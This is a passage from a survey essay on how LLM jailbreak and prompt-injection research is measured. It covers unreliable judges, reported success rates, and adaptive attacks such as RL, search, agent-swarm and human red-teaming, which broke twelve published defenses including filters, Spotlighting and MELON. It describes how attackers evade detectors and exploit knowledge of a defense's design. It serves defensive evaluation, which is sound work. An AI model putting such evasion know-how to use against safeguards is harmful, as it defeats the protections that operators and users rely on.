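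Jailbreaks may produce empty answers partly because they make the model worse at the task. Souly and colleagues tested their jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model trained to drop its safety behavior, so any loss in quality couldn't come from refusals. The jailbreaks that were best at getting other models to comply tended to lower the quality of Dolphin's answers. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the loss with questions that have known answers. They trained models to refuse harmless topics such as math and biology, then used eight jailbreaks to get answers anyway. In the worst case, accuracy on math fell by 92 percent. Math problems may not be a good stand-in for real misuse, but their answers can be checked.

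Counting refusal phrases is still misleading on newer models. Nguyen and colleagues tested translation attacks on three models in 2026 and found a success rate of 96.0 percent by keyword search and 2.7 percent with a judge that followed StrongREJECT's instructions. They read 50 of the responses, and in 31 the model had only translated the request back into English.

### Newer judges

In StrongREJECT, an LLM gives its overall impression of each response. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced this with a checklist for each of 200 requests, listing the facts and steps that a useful answer would need. The checklists have 4.3 items on average, and the LLM decides only which items appear in the response. An attack's score is the average share of items that appear. The best of ten attacks scored about 30 percent, which could mean complete answers to 30 percent of the requests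 or partial answers to all of them. Some of the ten had reached more than 90 percent in earlier tests, but those figures measure something different.

Checklists made the scores more consistent. When three LLMs judged the same responses, their scores varied at least 76 percent less than with older methods. Two experts labeled 700 cases and agreed with each other 93 percent of the time, about as often as the LLMs agreed with them. The *GuidedBench* team found that older judges sometimes underrate attacks too. Responses to PAIR attacks often include safety disclaimers, and the judges mistook some harmful responses for harmless ones.

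In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to remove such distractions before judging. One LLM agent splits the response into pieces, and another picks out those that answer the original request. Two more agents critique the selection's relevance and brevity, and the process repeats until the selection stops improving. A final agent decides whether the remaining text shows an understanding of the request and answers it completely. The team tested this system and eight older methods on 330 hand-labeled responses with no stock refusals. The table shows some results. Precision is the share of flagged responses that were real successes, and recall is the share of real successes that the judge flagged.

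| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailMeter | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| StrongREJECT | 81% | 69% | 26% |
| HarmBench, fine-tuned classifier | 80% | 53% | 85% |
| Refusal phrases plus Llama Guard, Meta's safety filter | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| JailbreakRadar | 29% | 24% | 99% |

Accuracy is a poor measure of the judges here. The recall figures imply that only 73 of the 330 responses were real successes, so a judge that labeled every response a failure would be right 78 percent of the time. The method with Llama Guard did this, while JailbreakRadar's judge labeled nearly every response a success.

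On *JailMeter*'s labels, StrongREJECT missed about three quarters of the successes, though its average error against its own human raters had been close to zero. The two teams used different responses and different definitions of success, and a judge usually does better on labels that follow its own definition. This also applies to *JailMeter*, whose team wrote the definition, labeled the responses and built the winning judge. Its 97 percent result would be more convincing if outsiders had chosen the labels.

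Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected a much larger set of human labels. Human raters agreed with StrongREJECT's judge on only 1,437 of the 6,642 responses it had flagged as harmful. The raters counted a response as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its information was wrong, so the disagreement did not arise because they required working instructions. Four other judges, tested on a subset in which half the responses were harmful, did only slightly better than chance on average.

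Every response in the set had already passed one judge, which excluded easy cases such as plain refusals, so the result doesn't show that judges perform near chance in general. Difficult cases can still determine which attack looks best. Best-of-N, which sends thousands of randomly altered copies of a request, had the highest success rate in one of Schwinn and colleagues' comparisons, but the lowest after they multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision. This correction is rough because it ignores successes that the judge missed. Having judges vote didn't solve the problem either, since on some requests they were nearly unanimous and wrong.

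### How judge errors distort comparisons

Best-of-N is especially vulnerable to judges that wrongly flag harmless responses. Beyer and colleagues note that each extra response gives the judge another chance to make this mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless responses, and its mistakes are independent, it will record a success on about 63 percent of requests after 100 attempts, even if the model never produces anything harmful.

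Judge errors can also make equally safe models look different. Suppose an attack's true success rate on a single attempt is r. The judge catches a share t of the real successes and wrongly flags a share f of the failures. The expected result is

ASR = t × r + f × (1 − r).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models, both with a true attack success rate of 50 percent, and a judge that is 80 percent accurate on each. On the first model, the judge catches 76 percent of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16 percent of failed ones, so the reported rate is 46 percent. On the second, it catches 90 percent and wrongly flags 30 percent, so the reported rate is 60 percent. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal that the difference between the two rates comes from the judge's errors.

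Judges treat models and attacks differently. Beyer and colleagues compared the judges from HarmBench and StrongREJECT on 5,269,564 responses. The two judges' attack success rates differed by up to 25 percent for some attacks and 24 percent for some models.

### Random verdicts

An LLM judge can also call the same response harmful once and harmless the next time if its temperature is set above zero. Temperature controls how much chance is involved when an LLM picks each token. At zero, the model should always pick the most likely token.

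Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, studied this at the chip company Qualcomm. They began with a practical complaint, that a jailbreak prompt from a method with a published success rate of 80 percent might work in only 5 of 10 tries. They ran four attacks (Best-of-N, PAIR, Crescendo and TAP, which searches a branching tree of prompts) on five open-weight models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Two versions of Llama Guard acted as judges, and the team repeated each attack with five random seeds. They counted a prompt as successful only if the judge returned "harmful" k times in a row:

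CAS = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_k,

where each r is 1 for a harmful verdict and 0 for a harmless one. CAS stands for "consistency for attack success", and the success rate becomes the share of prompts with a CAS of 1.

Requiring ten verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. PAIR's rate, for example, fell from 96 to 80 percent. The judge's temperature had a larger effect. With ten verdicts required, Crescendo's success rate was 86 percent at temperature 0 and 32 percent at temperature 1.

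With the judge's temperature at zero, asking for more verdicts made no difference. Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that the judge's randomness caused the entire drop. The result is therefore weak evidence for their original complaint, which was about models that comply once and then refuse. The precision of the figures is also unclear, because the paper mentions an evaluation set of 10 prompts in one place and bases its confidence intervals on 1,000 in another. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same throughout.

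In the remedy Monteuuis and colleagues propose, the program searching for a jailbreak keeps a prompt only if several separate responses to it are all judged harmful. Raising the requirement from one response to ten increased the final success rate by 12 to 30 points, because fewer prompts passed by chance. During the final test, the judge must again return several harmful verdicts in a row. They also ask authors to report both thresholds and the judge's temperature.

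Reporting these settings takes almost no effort and would make papers easier to compare. The case for requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row is weaker. A harmful response that the judge recognizes 95 percent of the time would pass ten checks only 60 percent of the time, so the rule reduces false alarms but misses some successful attacks. An attacker may also need only one harmful answer. Setting the judge's temperature to zero is simpler, but a judge can still be consistently wrong, and closed models may vary even at zero. When the team sent harmless prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6 at that setting, repeated answers were identical 58.5 percent of the time.

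### Choices that favor one side

Authors usually try several versions of a method before they publish one. Suppose someone tests ten variants of an attack on 100 requests, and every variant has a true success rate of 80 percent. Each measured rate has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 points. The highest of ten independent results is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true rate, so the best variant will score about 86 percent by luck. Likewise, if ten versions of a defense each let 20 percent of attacks through, the best will appear to let through about 14 percent.

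Testing several variants of an attack and reporting the best score can inflate the measured success rate. The inflation is probably smaller than it would be if the variants' results were independent, because variants tested on the same requests tend to fail on the same ones. Researchers can remove it by choosing the variant on one set of requests and reporting its score on another.

Attack authors also benefit from a lenient judge, a target that rarely refuses and a larger attempt budget than the older methods had. Some attacks use a judge's verdicts to guide their search, so the search may favor prompts that the judge wrongly counts as successes over prompts that jailbreak the model. The risk is greatest when the same judge scores the final result. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this overlap in their study, where one model helped run two of the attacks and also graded the responses.

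A defense looks better if its author allows only one attempt per request, sets the target model's temperature to zero and runs old attacks with their default settings. The choice of attack can also hide a weakness. GCG and several similar attacks are designed to make the model begin its answer with a fixed phrase that comes with the test set. According to Beyer and colleagues, R2D2, a defense trained against GCG, held up fairly well against other attacks that used the same phrases as targets but remained vulnerable to PAIR, which depends on them much less.

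Any attack on a model that refuses everything has a success rate of zero, so Beyer and colleagues also want defense papers to report how often the model refuses harmless requests. Few papers do this thoroughly. Authors can make any of these choices in good faith, since a cheap judge and default settings are also the easiest to use.

### When rough measures are enough

Beyer and colleagues also give arguments against their own position. Small test sets let researchers with little computing power try ideas quickly, and 50 requests can be enough if the effect is large. Perfect judges may be impossible because language is ambiguous, and existing ones keep improving. Image generation advanced quickly even though researchers criticized its standard metrics as biased and inconsistent with human perception.

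If one attack succeeds on 48 of 50 requests and another on 5, the difference is too large to attribute to chance, so a significance test is unnecessary. The same is true of the gap that Nasr and colleagues found between static and adaptive attacks. Some papers don't need a success rate at all. Chouldechova and colleagues note that researchers often attack a system just to show that a failure is possible, and a single harmful response can be enough for that.

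A large gap in measured success rates can come from biased measurement. Keyword search raised the success rate of translation attacks by 93 points, and Generation Exploitation led GCG by 58 points with 392 times as many responses to choose from. Testing more requests would have made both gaps look more certain without removing the bias. Rough measures are good enough for large effects only if both methods get the same requests and number of attempts, and if the judge makes similar mistakes on both. Researchers can check the judge by reading some of the responses themselves, and Beyer and colleagues suggest reading about 100 for each new attack or defense.

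## How defenses are tested against adaptive attacks

Once researchers publish a defense, attackers can read the paper. They can also send a prompt, look at the response, change the prompt and try again for as long as they have time and money. Cryptographers have long planned for opponents like this. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Nasr and colleagues want the same standard for LLMs, so they judge a defense by how it does against the strongest attacker, who has studied its design and has plenty of computing power.

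### Why fixed attacks make a defense look strong

Let S be the attacks in a fixed test set and A be everything an attacker could type. A static evaluation measures the share of requests on which something in S works. The worst case is the share on which something in A works. Since A includes all of S,

ASR with S ≤ ASR with A.

A static evaluation can therefore show that a defense is weak, if its attacks often succeed, but it can't show that the defense is strong. Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than the static ones, because the defense's developers usually know the static attacks beforehand. If they trained the defense on those attacks, or kept adjusting it until the attacks stopped working, a low success rate is expected.

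Old attacks also stop working on newer models that have no added defense. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, dropped AdvBench and JailbreakBench from their study because the undefended models already refused nearly everything in them. Attack success rates were 0.7 and 2.2 percent, which left a defense almost nothing to improve. Nasr and colleagues had a similar result on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools for office, banking and travel tasks. Its standard injection failed every time against GPT-5 Mini with no defense, so a paper could have reported an attack success rate of zero for any defense added to that model. An adaptive search succeeded in 75 percent of scenarios against the same undefended model. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new injections, describes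 a low success rate for static attacks as "cheaply earned", partly because it may be due to the model rather than the defense.

A fixed benchmark can make the weaker defense look better. Bayoumi and colleagues compared Spotlighting with a self-reminder, a note after the user's message that tells the model to decline harmful requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, attacks from a fixed benchmark succeeded 7.0 percent of the time against Spotlighting and 8.0 percent against the self-reminder, a difference well within chance. When the attacker had ten attempts per request, the rates were 31.3 and 16.3 percent, making Spotlighting about twice as easy to beat.

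A general-purpose attack program with default settings is often not much better than a fixed set of attack prompts. If the defense is a detector, for example, GCG does not optimize against it, so the detector catches GCG's string and the paper reports a low attack success rate. An adaptive attacker adds evading the detector to the goal of the search. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) did this to a detector with a reported attack success rate of 0 percent in some settings, and raised the rate to as much as 53.4 percent.

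The measured success rate of an adaptive attack also depends on which LLM writes it. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had teams of LLM agents share notes while they searched for prompt injections. When weaker Gemini models wrote the attacks, with 150 attempts at each scenario, Gemini 4 Argon resisted them in all or nearly all of the 100 scenarios. When Gemini 4 Argon wrote the attacks, it resisted them in only 87. A team that had only the weaker models would have reported an attack success rate of about zero.

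An adaptive attacker's advantage comes partly from having more tries. Bayoumi and colleagues found that ten attempts raised success rates by 8 to 40 percentage points over the fixed benchmark, depending on the model and defense. They then repeated the attack on 100 requests but hid the model's replies, so the only feedback to the attacking LLM was that each attempt had failed. It still succeeded on 70 requests against undefended Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 72 when the replies were visible. The figures against the team's strongest defense were 41 and 48. Most of the rise on this model therefore came from repetition. But the attacker was a small LLM with no description of the defense, so the comparison doesn't show how much an expert would gain from reading the paper.

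### Why authors still run weak tests

Adaptive tests are expensive. Nasr and colleagues' search allowed up to 800 queries in each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, or up to 64,000 queries for one defense on one model, while running the benchmark's standard injection once per scenario takes 80. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran static attacks on 420 cases but adaptive attacks on only 40, because the full set would have cost too much. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2025), a paper on defenses for Llama models, assumes that the attacks are already known. It calls this assumption "unrealistic" and says that testing more attacks would have exceeded the budget.

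The computation required is a weaker excuse for skipping adaptive tests of defenses on small models. Bayoumi and colleagues ran all eight of their adaptive tests in about 165 hours on one consumer graphics card, at about four minutes per request. Testing an agent built on a large model would take far more computation.

Authors also lack a dependable attack program, because the gradient methods that worked well on image classifiers are less reliable on LLMs. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) adapted GCG and TAP to attack agents. GCG requires access to the model's internals and TAP doesn't, yet on Qwen3-4B GCG succeeded 24.1 percent of the time and TAP 45.2 percent. The team attributes the gap to GCG's instability with a reasonable amount of compute. LLMs with strong safety training sometimes refused to write attacks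 for TAP, and attacks developed on the small open-weight models did not transfer to GPT-5. An author who gets a low success rate with one of these programs may not know whether the defense worked or the attack program failed.

Stronger attack programs exist, but outsiders often can't get them. Kurakin and colleagues note that most teams withhold their code or attacker models because they worry about misuse. They found only one adaptive attacker that was open-source and reproducible, and it succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios against an older Gemini model with its usual defenses.

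Researchers also have little incentive to break their own defenses. If a defense fails an adaptive test, they may have no paper. If it partly holds up, they have to report an attack success rate of perhaps 40 percent, while a rival reports 2 percent from a static test, and a hurried reviewer may prefer the rival. No one has measured how often this discourages adaptive testing, but it may help explain why so many researchers test only with public attacks. Nasr and colleagues urge researchers to spend time attacking their own defenses by hand, since they are often in the best position to find the weaknesses. Some of the team did attack their own work, but only after it was public. Chawin Sitawarin had co-written StruQ, one of the 12 defenses they broke, and Sander Schulhoff wrote the article they cite for another, Prompt Sandwiching.

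### Twelve defenses under stronger attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* covers four kinds of defense, including prompting, further training and filtering. Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add instructions to the prompt. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO uses an optimizer to find protective wording. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign rely on further training. Circuit Breakers trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content, while StruQ and MetaSecAlign train a model to ignore instructions that appear inside data. The filters are Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.

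The other two depend on a secret. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a hidden phrase while reading the incoming text, and treats the text as hostile if the model fails. MELON runs an agent a second time with a dummy task in place of the user's. If the agent still makes the same tool calls, MELON flags them as the result of instructions in the untrusted material.

Nasr and colleagues drew their attacks from four sources. Each attack involves proposing prompts, scoring the results and revising the promising ones.

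- The gradient attack was ordinary GCG, which the team ran only against RPO.
- In the reinforcement-learning attack, an LLM had five rounds to improve a prompt, and the team ran 32 such sessions for each item. They used the scores to update the LLM's parameters, so it became better at attacking that particular defense.
- In the search attack, one LLM rewrote earlier attempts and another rated the results from 1 to 10.
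- More than 500 people attacked agents by hand in an online competition.

The team picked the attacks they thought most likely to work on each defense. They also checked the successes by hand, because an attacking LLM can learn to raise its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. In the StruQ tests, for example, the attacking LLM earned a high score by repeating a string many times, which made the target model more likely to echo it but revealed little about the defense.

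The table pairs adaptive results with the most comparable weak results available. For defenses tested on AgentDojo, the weak result comes from the benchmark's standard injection on the same model, except for MetaSecAlign, whose weak result comes from the original paper. A dash marks a defense that the team tested on another benchmark, where that injection doesn't apply.

| Defense | Kind | Weak test | Adaptive attack | Model or test set |
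|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Added instructions | 1% | 99% | MetaSecAlign 70B |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Added instructions | 4% | 99% | MetaSecAlign 70B |
| RPO | Added instructions | – | 98% | HarmBench |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | – | 100% | HarmBench |
| StruQ | Training | – | 100% | Instruction-following tasks |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 2% | 96% | AgentDojo |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
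| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Data Sentinel | Secret | Near-zero missed attacks | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task | Text classification |
| MELON | Secret | 0% | 89% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

Most of the protection behind Spotlighting's 1 percent figure came from the model's training. The model, MetaSecAlign, is a version of Llama trained to resist injections, and the standard injection succeeded against it only 5 percent of the time without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the injection succeeded 30 percent of the time with no defense and 28 percent with Spotlighting. The adaptive search got past both MetaSecAlign's training and Spotlighting.

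MELON is the clearest example of what an attacker gains from knowing how a defense works. Without that knowledge, the search succeeded 76 percent of the time against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B, because it happened to find injections that worked only in the real run. Once the attacking LLM had the MELON paper's method and implementation, the rate rose to 95 percent.

PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but it made the agent much less useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74 percent of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks with no defense and 39 percent with PIGuard. Protect AI caused the same drop and gave less protection. The prompt-based defenses mostly did not affect performance on ordinary tasks.

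The competition had 40 challenges across ten models and five defenses. Participants could watch the agent reason and use its tools, but weren't told whether a defense was present. The team could compare people with the automated search on 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69 percent of them, and at least one participant succeeded in every one. That comparison favors the humans, because up to several hundred people attempted a scenario while the search had one run. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the search. These results are a good reason to include people in a test, but they don't show that a typical person beats the search.

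The share of successful submissions is an even less reliable guide. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7 percent of submissions succeeded against Spotlighting, compared with 28.8 percent with no defense. Spotlighting probably didn't help the attackers. The rules rewarded short prompts, so people who had already won a challenge had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, and each success raised the rate.

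Nasr and colleagues conclude that near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are poor evidence of a strong defense, and that defenses with such results are often among the easiest to break with a new attack. They recommend automated attacks for finding failures, but warn that surviving one doesn't prove a defense robust. They also don't want researchers to train defenses against the paper's particular attacks, since those would become another fixed test set. They argue that an evaluation that finds no successful attack can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken", so its value depends on how hard the evaluators tried to break it.

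### How far the results reach

The percentages in the table can't be used to rank the defenses. The team followed each original paper's test where possible, so the requests, models and definitions of success differ. For example, an attack on StruQ succeeds if the model produces a specific phrase, while an attack on Circuit Breakers succeeds only if the model produces harmful content.

The team mostly tested defenses one at a time, but companies often combine several. They report that their attacks also got past combinations of filters, and they tested external defenses on MetaSecAlign, which amounts to testing two layers. PIGuard and MetaSecAlign together still let 64 percent of attacks through. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that a combination of detectors based on independent signals should be harder to fool than one stronger detector. That is plausible if changes that hide an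 attack from one detector expose it to another, but only an adaptive attack on the whole combination can confirm it.

The team did not test prompt-injection defenses such as CaMeL, which choose an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because injections were certain to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. The team adds that these defenses suit only a limited set of tasks, since many useful tasks require an agent to read something before deciding what to do. The results therefore give no reason to expect injections to break these defenses in the same way.

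Spotlighting seems to have helped on GPT-5 Mini, at least within 800 queries, even though Nasr and colleagues write that prompt-based defenses add no robustness. The search succeeded in 75 percent of scenarios with no defense, 47 percent with Spotlighting and 49 percent with PIGuard. With 80 scenarios, the gap between 75 and 47 is nearly four standard errors, although the search's results vary a lot from run to run. Nasr and colleagues expect that running more searches in parallel would break GPT-5 Mini too. That is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it.

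He and colleagues later tested seven of the same defenses and found a smaller gap. On a model with 4 billion parameters, the defenses' worst results averaged 21.7 percent under static attacks and 41.8 percent under adaptive ones. Even this gap may exaggerate the effect of adaptation, because the static figure covers all 420 cases, while the adaptive figure covers only 40 that the team had chosen as vulnerable. The results support the claim that static tests understate the danger, but they don't justify expecting any adaptive attack to reach 90 percent.

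*The Attacker Moves Second* has several authors who work for companies that sell defended models, so they have an interest in which defenses look weak. But the paper does test a Google product, Model Armor, and its attacks broke Gemini 2.5 Pro with no added defense in every scenario. None of the 12 defenses tested came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Most of the defenses are public, so outsiders can repeat much of the work, but the reinforcement-learning attack used a closed model with no safety training, which few outsiders could obtain.

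### How much effort an attacker should be allowed

Some people who build defenses object that real attackers don't have unlimited time or computing power. Many paste in a prompt they found online and give up if it fails. A filter that catches those prompts prevents some harm, even if an expert can get around it. Nasr and colleagues accept this and call detectors a useful but limited part of a larger defense.

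Making attacks harder also has value, and Bayoumi and colleagues describe this as the aim of their defense. The UK testers found that some models take hours to jailbreak instead of minutes, a delay that will deter some people even though a patient attacker still succeeds. A company can use the extra time to notice repeated attempts and close the account. Laboratory attackers may also get help that real ones don't. When Nasr and colleagues attacked filters, their search received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which a commercial service could easily hide.

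Nasr and colleagues answer that they wanted to know whether the defenses work at all, not how hard each one is to break. Security researchers usually assume a well-resourced attacker so that a result reflects the strength of the defense rather than the tester's limited resources. The team doesn't object to defenses that rely on attacks requiring a lot of computation, as cryptography does. But breaking good encryption would take more computation than anyone can supply, and they don't think a defense deserves similar trust if someone can break it by running a cluster of GPUs for 24 hours.

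Their AgentDojo results provide a stronger answer, at least for the defenses tested there. In scenarios where the search succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defense. Against Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median was 14. An ordinary user could send that many messages in an afternoon, so the dispute about unlimited budgets hardly matters for a defense that weak.

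The query budget matters more for stronger systems. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 87 percent of Kurakin and colleagues' scenarios after 150 queries but 66 percent after the full budget of 320. Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 31 to 6 percent. Which number is relevant depends on whether the attacker can make 150 attempts or 320 before someone intervenes. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) says that disagreements about whether a defense works are often disagreements about what the attacker can do. Publishing the success rate at several budgets would settle many of these disagreements, because readers could pick the budget that fits their situation.

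But the effort needed to break a defense depends on the attacker's model. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted attacks in 73 percent of scenarios when a copy of itself wrote them and 34 percent when Gemini 4 Argon did, with the same number of queries. As attackers gain access to better models, a defense that once took a day to break may take an hour. A paper that claims only to make attacks harder therefore needs to state which attacker it tested and when. Where a single success could be disastrous, it is safer to assume an attacker with ample resources, as Nasr and colleagues prefer.

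### What a credible test includes

A credible test begins with a written account of what the attacker knows, what they can see and how many attempts they get. The attacker should know the defense's design, and the evaluators should change the attack to exploit it. The account should also list what the attacker can't do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses*, for instance, assumes an attacker who can write to at least one source that the agent reads but can't alter the model's parameters or the code that enforces its rules.

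Authors then need evidence that the attack works. The simplest check is to run it with the same budget on the undefended model and on an older defense known to fail. If the attack does badly there too, its low success rate against the new defense is weak evidence that the defense works. No automated attack finds every weakness, so a good test uses more than one kind of attack and includes some manual work. Hiring outside attackers is better still, if the authors can afford it. Nasr and colleagues think companies should give outside attackers full details of the defense.

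*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, distinguishes two tests that authors sometimes confuse. The first uses attacks held back during development to check whether a defense works on new examples from a chosen range. The second attacks the finished defense again to check whether it has only moved the weakness somewhere else. A defense can pass the first test and fail the second. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing prompt-injection defenses, reports that defenses that worked on one benchmark often failed on others, which is a reason to use several.

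The results should include any loss of usefulness to ordinary users. In the *AutoDojo* tests, PIGuard and Protect AI reduced the agents' usefulness by a quarter to a half on every model, because they removed harmless text that the agents needed. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends tabulating attack and task outcomes jointly, so that readers can see whether a defense stopped only the attack or the user's task as well. Repeated runs also help show which results are reliable. When Bayoumi and colleagues repeated their attack with a new random seed, the total number of successes stayed the same, but about a quarter of the individual requests changed outcome. A list of the requests a defense protects against would therefore be much less reliable than the total.

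Finally, others should be able to attack the defense. Publishing the code and a simple way to send prompts takes little effort and lets them try ideas the authors missed.

### Defense papers from 2026

The evaluation of RETA by He and colleagues meets most of these conditions. RETA trains an agent to check before each action whether the action follows from the user's request. The attacker knows the technical details of the defense, apart from secret credentials, and revises injections after watching the agent. Six adaptive attacks each succeeded less than 10 percent of the time. The average success rates on two models were 2.92 and 3.75 percent, or seven and nine successes in 240 runs, with 40 cases per attack. The paper also reports how often the agent completed the user's task. The sample is small, so if an attack succeeds in three of 40 cases, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from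 about 3 to 20 percent. Choosing vulnerable cases made the test harder, which counts in RETA's favor, but all six attacks were automated.

Derya and Sunar gave the attacker more knowledge. After breaking JBShield, they built a replacement, RTV, which looks for unusual patterns across several layers of a model's internal activations. They attacked it with full access to the model and the defense. Their best attack succeeded 7 percent of the time and took 13 times as much computation. The main weakness of this test is that the attack was a variant of GCG, a gradient attack, and Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks unreliable. A search by LLMs or a few determined people might do better.

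Bayoumi and colleagues tested a layered defense that adds instructions to every request and then has the model review its own answer. It had the lowest attack success rates in their study, but an attacker with ten attempts per request still got past it on 45.0 percent of requests on Qwen and 11.7 percent on Llama. The attacker had a small budget and no description of the defense, so the defense is probably weaker than these results show. It also increased wrongful refusals of safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, from 9.6 to 19.6 percent on Qwen and from 8.0 to 25.6 percent on Llama. The paper reports that an earlier version added the instructions only when a classifier flagged a request as risky. The team dropped the classifier because it passed 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and those requests accounted for 73 percent of the successful attacks.

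*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more persistent attacker, an LLM agent that kept changing its approach over hundreds of rounds. It launched over 20,000 attacks on nine setups and eventually got past every defense that relied on the model to guard its own secrets. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each response before the user saw it, allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This is strong evidence, but only for the narrow task of protecting stored secrets, where a program can search each response for a known secret. Harmful advice can't be checked for in the same way because it could take countless forms.

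Other 2026 papers still use static tests, though some say so clearly. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, assumes an attacker who gets no feedback and never adapts. In *AlcaTRAz*, Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026) tested a defense that inserts punctuation at selected points in a prompt to disrupt jailbreaks. They used 33 models and 22 types of attack, a much wider range than in most papers, and had five people rate responses to help choose a reliable judge. But they fixed every attack in advance. They do not claim that the defense withstands an attacker who knows its insertion rule, and they present it as one layer among several. Because the rule never changes, anyone who obtained it could work out exactly how the defense would alter a prompt before sending it.

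## How often published defenses are later broken

Authors' own tests often make a defense look stronger than it is, so attacks by other researchers are a useful check. The best records of such attacks come from older work on image classifiers. Three times between 2017 and 2020, a team tried to break every defense in a set of published ones.

### Three audits of image-classifier defenses

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods for detecting manipulated images, taken from the first seven papers on the subject. They evaded all ten by tailoring their attacks to each one. Five of the methods gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. One detector caught 98.5 percent of manipulated images when the attacker didn't know it was there. When Carlini and Wagner targeted it directly, they succeeded every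 time, altering the images only about 10 percent more than in attacks that ignored the detector.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined the defenses accepted at ICLR that year that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. It excluded two that came with mathematical proofs. Its attacks broke six of the remaining nine completely and one partly. All seven defenses hid the gradients that attack programs follow, sometimes unintentionally, but did not remove the underlying weakness. The paper appeared in February 2018, before the conference took place.

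Authors responded by testing more carefully. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defense papers included adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The team still got past all 13 defenses it chose, using existing attack tools. A common mistake in testing was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. The team contacted the group behind each defense. One group didn't reply, and all the others accepted that the attacks worked.

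| Audit | How the team chose the defenses | Tested | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | Methods from the first seven papers on detection | 10 | 10 |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | ICLR 2018 defenses that claimed to withstand full access, without proofs | 9 | 7, one of them partly |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | Papers from three leading conferences, one for each idea | 13 | 13 |

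"Broken" in the last row means that the defended model's accuracy under attack was well below what its authors had reported. Tramèr and colleagues weren't trying to reduce accuracy to zero, although most of the 13 defenses were no better than an ordinary model.

Athalye and colleagues also published five warning signs that a defense is hiding its gradients, and cautioned that the signs might not cover every case. Other researchers then turned this advice on finding flaws into another fixed test, treating a defense that showed none of the signs as sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) studied defenses that add random noise to a network and concluded that the checklist couldn't establish whether a defense hides its gradients.

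### Circuit Breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, published their defense in June 2024. To disrupt the model's processing when it starts to write something harmful, the training minimizes

a × max(0, cos(h, h′)) + b × ‖g − g′‖.

Here h and h′ are the activations of the original and the retrained model on harmful text, and g and g′ are their activations on ordinary text. The first term pushes the new activations on harmful text until they are at right angles to the old ones. The second term keeps the model's behavior on ordinary text the same. During training, a shrinks and b grows.

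This formula doesn't refer to any particular attack, so Zou and colleagues expected the defense to work on unseen attacks. They tested it under ten conditions, including one with no attack. The average attack success rate fell from 76.7 to 9.8 percent on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and from 38.1 to 3.8 percent on Llama-3-8B. Scores on standard tests of ability hardly changed.

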